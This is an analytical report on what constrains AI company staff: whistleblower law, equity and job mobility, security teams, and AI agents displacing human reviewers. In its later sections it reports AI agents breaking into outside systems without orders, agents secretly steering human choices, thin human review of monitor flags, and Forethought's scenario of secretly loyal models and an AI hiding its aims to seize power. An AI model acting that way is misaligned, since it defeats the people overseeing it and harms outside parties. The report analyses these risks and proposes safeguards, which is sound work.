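The weak points of the whistleblower protections in California's AI safety law are coverage and penalties. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts covered contractors and board members, but a final amendment removed them. LawAI thinks a court could read "covered employee" to include most security staff, or only a small safety team. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The employee can also sue for damages.

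In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive protects a much wider group, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* notes that before 2 August 2026 this protection did not automatically cover reports of AI Act breaches. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people with a professional connection to a developer can anonymously write to the Commission's AI Office and answer its questions. The AI Office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Judging by its description, the inbox accepts reports from people anywhere, but an engineer employed in California can't assume that European law would protect her from dismissal.

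The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, who could report violations of federal law, a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, and security lapses that might let foreigners acquire AI technology (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before a new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will by then control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

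| Disclosure | California | EU | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee tells the authorities about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected unless it also involves a breach of EU law | Protected if the company failed to respond properly |
| Any employee tells the authorities that the company broke its published framework | Protected | Protected if this also breaches the AI Act | Depends on whether it also involves a federal violation, a security lapse or an unanswered danger |
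| Contractor reports the same breach | Probably not protected | Protected if this also breaches the AI Act | As for an employee |
| Employee gives a newspaper confidential evidence | Not protected by SB 53 | Protected only in limited cases, such as imminent danger or after official reports failed | Not its purpose, which is disclosure to the government |
| Employee tells an outside researcher more than the company allows | Not protected by SB 53 | Protected only in the same limited cases | Not its purpose |

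In the last two rows, the employee will usually have broken her confidentiality agreement, and the company can dismiss her and perhaps sue. Many insiders take that risk anonymously. AIWI observed in 2026 that anonymous disclosures through journalists were far outpacing public ones.

### Refusing to do the work

An employee can also object by refusing to take part. California protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, and OpenAI's policy protects those who refuse to take part in misconduct, which it defines mainly as breaches of law or company policy. Neither clearly protects an engineer who refuses to start a lawful, properly authorised training run because she thinks it is dangerous.

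How much her refusal achieves depends on whether the company can replace her. Suppose any of 20 engineers could start the run alone, and each has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them refuse is about 1%, so the head of research can keep asking until somebody agrees. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with the most willing engineer in the role of the mistaken optimist. Now suppose the run needs ten specialists whom nobody can replace. Even if each has only a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 65%. The specialists could block a good project in the same way.

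Refusal is strongest when many people act together and leaders still need them. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used this power against their board.

### The revolt of 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the authority to do this, so the decision was sanctioned. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

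In Hirschman's terms, the threat of exit gave the employees' voice great force. Microsoft's offer made leaving easy, and so many people were ready to go that little of the company would have remained. But the episode is weak evidence that staff will act as a check on leaders, because the employees overturned a decision by the board, which was meant to check the chief executive. They may have been right, as the board had explained itself badly. They also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employee shares would have valued the company at about $86 billion.

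The protest was also unusually safe. Employees were supporting the man who would be their boss if they won, so those who refused to sign may have had more to fear than those who signed. An engineer who opposes her chief executive takes a greater risk by speaking up than by staying silent.

### Silence as a condition of leaving

OpenAI's exit agreements show how a company can let employees leave but discourage them from speaking out. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Deferred pay normally stops giving a company leverage over employees once it has vested, but these terms extended that leverage past their departure, when they would otherwise have been free to speak.

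One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Most people would be unwilling to give up that much. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would release former employees from them. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, gave the company credit but said that staff "may still fear other forms of retaliation", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

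Insiders also complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require employees to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports, and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. Transformer notes that this followed a damaging public row, which is some evidence that publicity led OpenAI to release the policy when private objections had not.

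### Warnings that reached the board

Staff who have access to leaders can still fail to persuade them. In a Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI said that employees had been raising concerns about its security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. They had told top executives and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain sensitive information. Anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some of those who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security.

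Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He gave it to some board members after a hacker had taken details of GPT-4 from the company's internal messages. OpenAI dismissed him the following year. He says he was dismissed for taking his concerns to the board, which OpenAI has denied.

The company eventually hired a new head of security, in October 2024, and has restricted access to sensitive work. According to one of Reuters' sources, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving security in August 2026. This followed two incidents in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and outside researchers got into some of OpenAI's internal systems. The timing suggests that the incidents influenced management more than the warnings had. But the sources are anonymous and critical of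 the company, and they would have had less reason to complain about a warning that led to a quiet fix.

California law would give such warnings only partial protection today. An employee could report that OpenAI had failed to protect its model weights as it had promised in its framework. She would find it harder to show that loose access to research notes created a catastrophic risk. The federal bill would protect her better, because it covers security lapses directly.

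### Speaking in public

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which Jasmine Wang signed, asked the US government for a slowdown, something its signatories could do without needing any secret information. In a post that thezvi reproduces, Wang guessed that the 1,386 names were 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. If everyone who signed worked for such a company, her guess implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees. The letter drew a far smaller share of staff than the revolt of 2023, and asking the government to act harms a company much less than threatening to resign.

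In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports a broader reaction from lawmakers than earlier staff warnings had received. Recent incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems probably made lawmakers more receptive. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, publicly called Coxon "correct", so at least some staff felt able to agree with him without leaving.

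Public statements of this kind are much safer for the employee than a leak, because opinions about AI needn't reveal anything confidential. For the same reason, they give regulators little to investigate. A lawmaker who wants to know whether a company skipped a particular test still needs someone to report it.

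## How job mobility and automation change the force of these controls

The threat of dismissal deters people who would lose something by leaving, but many AI company staff have become rich and could easily get jobs at rivals. Staff can also stop leaders who need them by refusing to cooperate, but this check weakens as AI agents take over much of the work.

### What staff stand to lose

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at an issue price of $83. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, people with options to buy its shares had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September. About $73 billion of this had vested. The unvested $46 billion averages almost $9 million per employee, although Anthropic's filing doesn't show who holds how much.

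Many technology companies let shares vest over four years, a quarter at the end of the first year and the rest gradually afterwards. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* explains that people who leave generally keep their vested shares and lose the rest, though terms at OpenAI can differ between employees. So in the deterrence condition, only unvested shares add to L, what an employee loses if dismissed. The table applies this to Ruth, using invented figures and the same one-in-five chance of detection as before.

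| Ruth's situation | Cost of dismissal (L) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| She has $1 million of unvested shares, which no rival would replace | $1.3 million | $0.26 million |
| A rival would replace the shares, or they have all vested | $0.3 million | $0.06 million |
| The unvested shares have risen to $8 million, and a rival would replace only $1 million | $7.3 million | $1.46 million |
| No AI company will hire her, and she earns $0.3 million a year elsewhere | $2.8 million | $0.56 million |

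Rapid growth in a company's value can make dismissal very expensive for staff with unvested options. Options that Anthropic granted in 2024 let staff buy shares at an average of $1.30. An employee dismissed with 100,000 of these options unvested would lose about $8.2 million at the issue price. If the share price halved, the loss would fall to about $4 million, so the deterrent could weaken in a crisis.

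Vesting is reducing the amount employees could forfeit. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that 51% of the gains on options had vested by 30 June and 61% three months later. New grants increase the amount, and Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of expense to record for another kind of share award, over an average of about two years.

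Vested shares still give their owner a reason not to damage the company. If a scandal cut the share price by 5%, an employee with $10 million of shares would lose $500,000, even if nobody traced the scandal to her. But the prospect of such a loss might also discourage her from publicly reporting a danger.

### Money already in the bank

Staff can also sell vested shares. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. OpenAI has since bought back about $7 billion more, according to Walter (2026) in *OpenAI-Aktie* (in German). Anthropic's 2025 buyback was limited to $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Since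 Anthropic went public, most of its non-founder staff have been able to sell 10% of their holdings, and they may sell another 35% after the annual results.

The effect of this wealth depends on the employee's motive. Suppose, as economists often do, that each doubling of wealth matters equally to a person. One engineer has savings of $1 million and another has $30 million, and each would lose $1.3 million if dismissed. The loss would hurt the richer engineer only about a twentieth as much. But a $100,000 bribe would also appeal to her much less, so the detection probability needed to deter her is only slightly higher, at about 7.5% compared with 5.5% for the other engineer.

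Wealth makes bribes less tempting, but it doesn't weaken motives such as conscience, curiosity or revenge. Share sales therefore probably weaken the company's hold over staff with strong convictions much more than they expose it to bribery. Such staff include engineers who leak a model's design as well as those who tell a regulator about a danger.

### Moving to a rival

California law makes it easy for staff to change employers. With a few exceptions, such as the sale of a business, the state's Business and Professions Code voids non-compete clauses, which forbid someone to work for a competitor after leaving. Since 2024 this has applied wherever the employee signed the contract, and an employer breaks the law just by trying to enforce such a clause. Companies can still enforce confidentiality agreements and sue over stolen trade secrets. English courts, by contrast, enforce non-competes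 they consider reasonable, which can restrict Google DeepMind's staff in London.

A non-compete that kept Ruth out of AI work for a year would raise the cost to her of being dismissed by up to $0.8 million, but it would also penalise her for resigning in protest. Because California bans non-competes, staff there have less to fear from dismissal and can threaten more credibly to leave. The threat to leave gave OpenAI's staff their power over the board in 2023.

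AI companies hire each other's staff. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced moves to OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week of June 2026. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) put Anthropic's two-year staff retention at 80%, and Fortune (2025) gives SignalFire's figures for DeepMind and OpenAI as 78% and 67%. Anyone who leaves after two years gives up half of a standard four-year grant, so for about a third of OpenAI's recruits, unvested shares were not enough to keep them. Some may not have left by choice, and others may have joined a rival that replaced the shares.

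Newer figures are harder to interpret because they compare hires with departures, so they depend on growth as well as loyalty. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio for 2025 was 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. If two companies of 1,000 people each lose 100, the one that hires 200 has a ratio of 2 and the one that hires 2,200 has a ratio of 22, although their staff are equally likely to leave.

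A bad reputation should make the next job harder to find, especially in a small field, but employers can disagree about who deserves one. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026 from Thinking Machines, a start-up they had co-founded. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, mention reports that the start-up believed the two had engaged in "unethical conduct". The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI may have had good reason to discount it. Still, it did not stop OpenAI from quickly rehiring them. Many financial advisers also find new work after misconduct, though less famous engineers might have more trouble than Zoph and Metz did.

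### Newcomers and norms

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82% of its staff had been there for less than 21 months. Many recruits must therefore have learned the company's habits from other recent recruits.

Newcomers may still have professional norms from earlier jobs. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, lists Google and Meta as the two largest sources of recruits to both Anthropic and OpenAI. People from those companies will usually know that a colleague should review their code, but they may not know who must approve a training run or what they may tell an outside evaluator. xAI blamed its first unauthorised edit to Grok on such a newcomer. A fast-growing company can't rely on staff to pick up these rules gradually, and would do better to teach them in the first week.

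Mobility could also help norms spread. If engineers at several companies expected written approval before a large training run, people who moved between those companies would take the expectation with them. The same would be true of a habit of skipping approval.

### Spy-hunters and closed offices

AI companies have responded to the risk of theft by hiring people who used to catch spies. Revelio Labs, which tracks recruitment, told Reuters that explicit counter-intelligence jobs at leading AI developers had appeared only in the last couple of years. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. In August 2025 OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security.

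*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into AI companies' defences against state espionage. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warns of applicants with false identities, and of governments and competitors that might pressure people after they join the company. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

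Vetting may keep out an applicant whom a foreign intelligence service has already recruited, while monitoring raises the chance of detecting someone who changes sides later. Closed offices leave fewer people able to take a secret, but also fewer who could notice a dangerous project and report it.

After the early selling periods, most Anthropic employees must schedule share sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that this should let executives discuss sensitive information more openly, because staff can't quickly trade on it. The rules wouldn't stop employees from betting on company secrets in prediction markets, as OpenAI said one of its employees had done.

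No company has published evidence that its new security teams have reduced unsanctioned action. OpenAI found a recorder in an executive conference room more than a year after it hired Mahairas. Its defences may have been weak, since prosecutors believe the device had been working for weeks, or better-trained staff may have found something they would once have missed.

Outsiders who work in security also doubt that these teams can control the people at the top. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML, estimated that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk of a spy targeting an executive. Kathy Lavinder, a recruiter, told Reuters, "Security teams don't have a veto." Both sell related services and so may have an interest in stressing the problem, but an employee would clearly find it hard to investigate the person who decides her pay.

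### The work that agents now do

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research, describes how companies are delegating AI development to AI agents, including the work itself, its review and eventually the decisions. At Anthropic, agents "led" 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. An agent led work if it completed most of a task from a general request, while people supervised, corrected and approved the results. By November, agents were writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's main codebase. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

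People review very little of this activity for signs of danger. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that those 50 make up 0.0001% or less of agent activity on the company's most-used internal platform. They estimate that monitors at OpenAI pass on between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' activity for review.

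These percentages cover only dedicated safety review, not engineers' checks of the code that agents write for them. Automated monitors examine far more than people do. Apollo is an outside assessor, so it has an interest in promoting scrutiny, but the underlying figures come from the companies. A more serious problem is that each company chose what to measure and publish.

### One employee with many agents

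AI agents let one person do work that used to require several. An unapproved training run might once have needed help from the people who looked after the data, the code and the computers, and any of them might have asked who had approved it. Suppose four colleagues would have had to help, and each had an independent 39% chance of reporting the run, the highest reporting rate in MITRE's experiment with recruitment messages. The chance that at least one would report it is 86%. If agents do all four jobs, the company loses this way of detecting the run.

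Automation may also give the company a new check, because its systems can record every instruction an employee gives to AI agents, and an agent might refuse one. But records help only if somebody examines them, and people read about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag. The filters presumably select the most alarming cases, so a blatant theft is much more likely than that to be read by a person, though a carefully disguised one may not be.

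Agents also make it harder to trace an act to a person. If Ruth tells an agent to stop the complaints about aspirin, and it rewrites the instructions on medicines, she can say she never asked for the change. Her claim would be believable after a year in which agents broke into outside companies without orders. To judge it, the company would need to keep her exact request as well as a log of the edit.

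### Managers who can check less

Daniel, the research manager, could properly check five of the 30 training runs that researchers proposed each week. If agents helped researchers propose 150, he could check only one in 30. If one run in ten were bad, there would be 15 bad runs a week, and he would still stop only one every two weeks. A shortage of computing power might limit the number of runs, but agents also produce code, data and test results that somebody ought to check.

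Daniel could ask an agent to read the proposals and recommend which to approve. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent secretly favoured. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen it unaided. If Daniel came to rely on such recommendations, he would keep the formal authority to decide, but real authority would pass to the agent or to whoever had written its instructions.

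People may also be too slow. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Its new Control Room should make stopping a run faster once somebody gives the order, but it would not help reviewers get through a large number of warnings. At 50 transcripts a week, they would need almost two years to read 5,000, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

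Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing human reviewers with deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. American airport security similarly adds images of fictitious weapons to the X-ray screens that staff watch. Such a test would show whether Daniel was really checking, which his signature can't. The results would probably overstate how carefully he usually checks, since people are more careful when they suspect a test.

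### Leaders who need fewer people

In late 2026 AI companies still need their staff to set the broad direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their companies. The pay that rivals offer such researchers suggests that they are hard to replace.

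Companies also have strong reasons to reduce this dependence. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

When a company replaces staff with AI agents, fewer people are left who can refuse. Suppose agents took over eight of the ten specialist jobs in the earlier example of a dangerous training run. If each specialist had a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refused would fall from 65% to 19%. The risk that a specialist would block a good project or steal the company's model weights would also fall.

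Voting rights could preserve some of the staff's influence after their labour becomes less important. One class of Anthropic shares gives employees votes on special matters. But thezvi notes that employees and founders together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board, so these votes may strengthen the founders as well as restrain them.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends this concern from companies to states. Even dictators still depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that surpassed the best human experts and could control robots might replace all of them. If its developers made it loyal to one person, that person could seize power with little or no human help.

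The process could begin inside an AI company. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for the system to have ethical limits too, but managers argue successfully that these would reduce productivity. The chief executive can later order the system to make its successors secretly loyal to her. Those models pass the loyalty on to later generations, and an army eventually deploys one. The engineers who might have reported the order are gone, and the decision to replace them may have been properly sanctioned.

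The argument assumes that human staff are a real check, and the evidence for this is mixed. Most of Milgram's participants obeyed, and OpenAI's staff exerted their greatest collective pressure to restore their chief executive. But one person can be enough to make a plot fail. If 100 employees knew about a plot and each had only a 2% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would report it. With ten employees, the chance would be 18%. Even a mostly obedient workforce may therefore offer considerable protection, provided that its members decide independently.

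The argument also depends on AI far more capable than today's. Agents have taken on much more AI research since Forethought published it, and AI companies expect agents to be able to develop their own successors without human help in 2027 or 2028, though these companies have a commercial interest in such forecasts. Replacing soldiers with reliable robots would be a further step, although a plotter might instead hack military systems that were already automated.

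The most doubtful premise is that the AI agents would be loyal. Developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will do what they intend, so a plotter would risk the agents refusing to help or revealing the plan. Forethought answers that an AI system could conceal its own aims well enough for the plotter to trust it, and might then seize power for itself. In that case, the system's disloyalty to the plotter would do little to protect anyone else.

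Other institutions would also resist. The head of an AI company commands no soldiers, and governments, courts and competitors would still have their own people and AI systems. Forethought accepts that the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead of the others, but considers it serious even if several companies are similarly advanced.

AI staff might be a better check than people, since a company could train them to refuse unlawful orders and they would have no careers to protect. But thousands of copies of one model would not judge an order independently. If an executive secretly changed the model, or found an instruction that got round its training, every copy might comply.

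Forethought has proposed safeguards to address this. Developers would write rules that forbid models from helping with a coup or inserting secret loyalties, and several independent groups would test whether models followed them. Auditors would examine the models, their training data and the code used to train them. Security would have to hold even against senior executives. Companies would share information about their models and computing power, and give several independent parties access to the most capable systems. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

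Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It argues, however, that some, such as government oversight, are outside any one leader's control, and that a leader may never think of seizing power if no clear opportunity appears. The risk of removal is a good reason to prefer safeguards that outsiders operate. An internal rule that bars executives from changing the model on their own protects much less if they can dismiss whoever enforces it.

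Companies could also publish a list of decisions reserved for humans, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend. The list could sensibly include large training runs, internal deployments and any weakening of the monitors. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which. Such a list would restrain a chief executive only if she could not replace some of the people whose approval was required.
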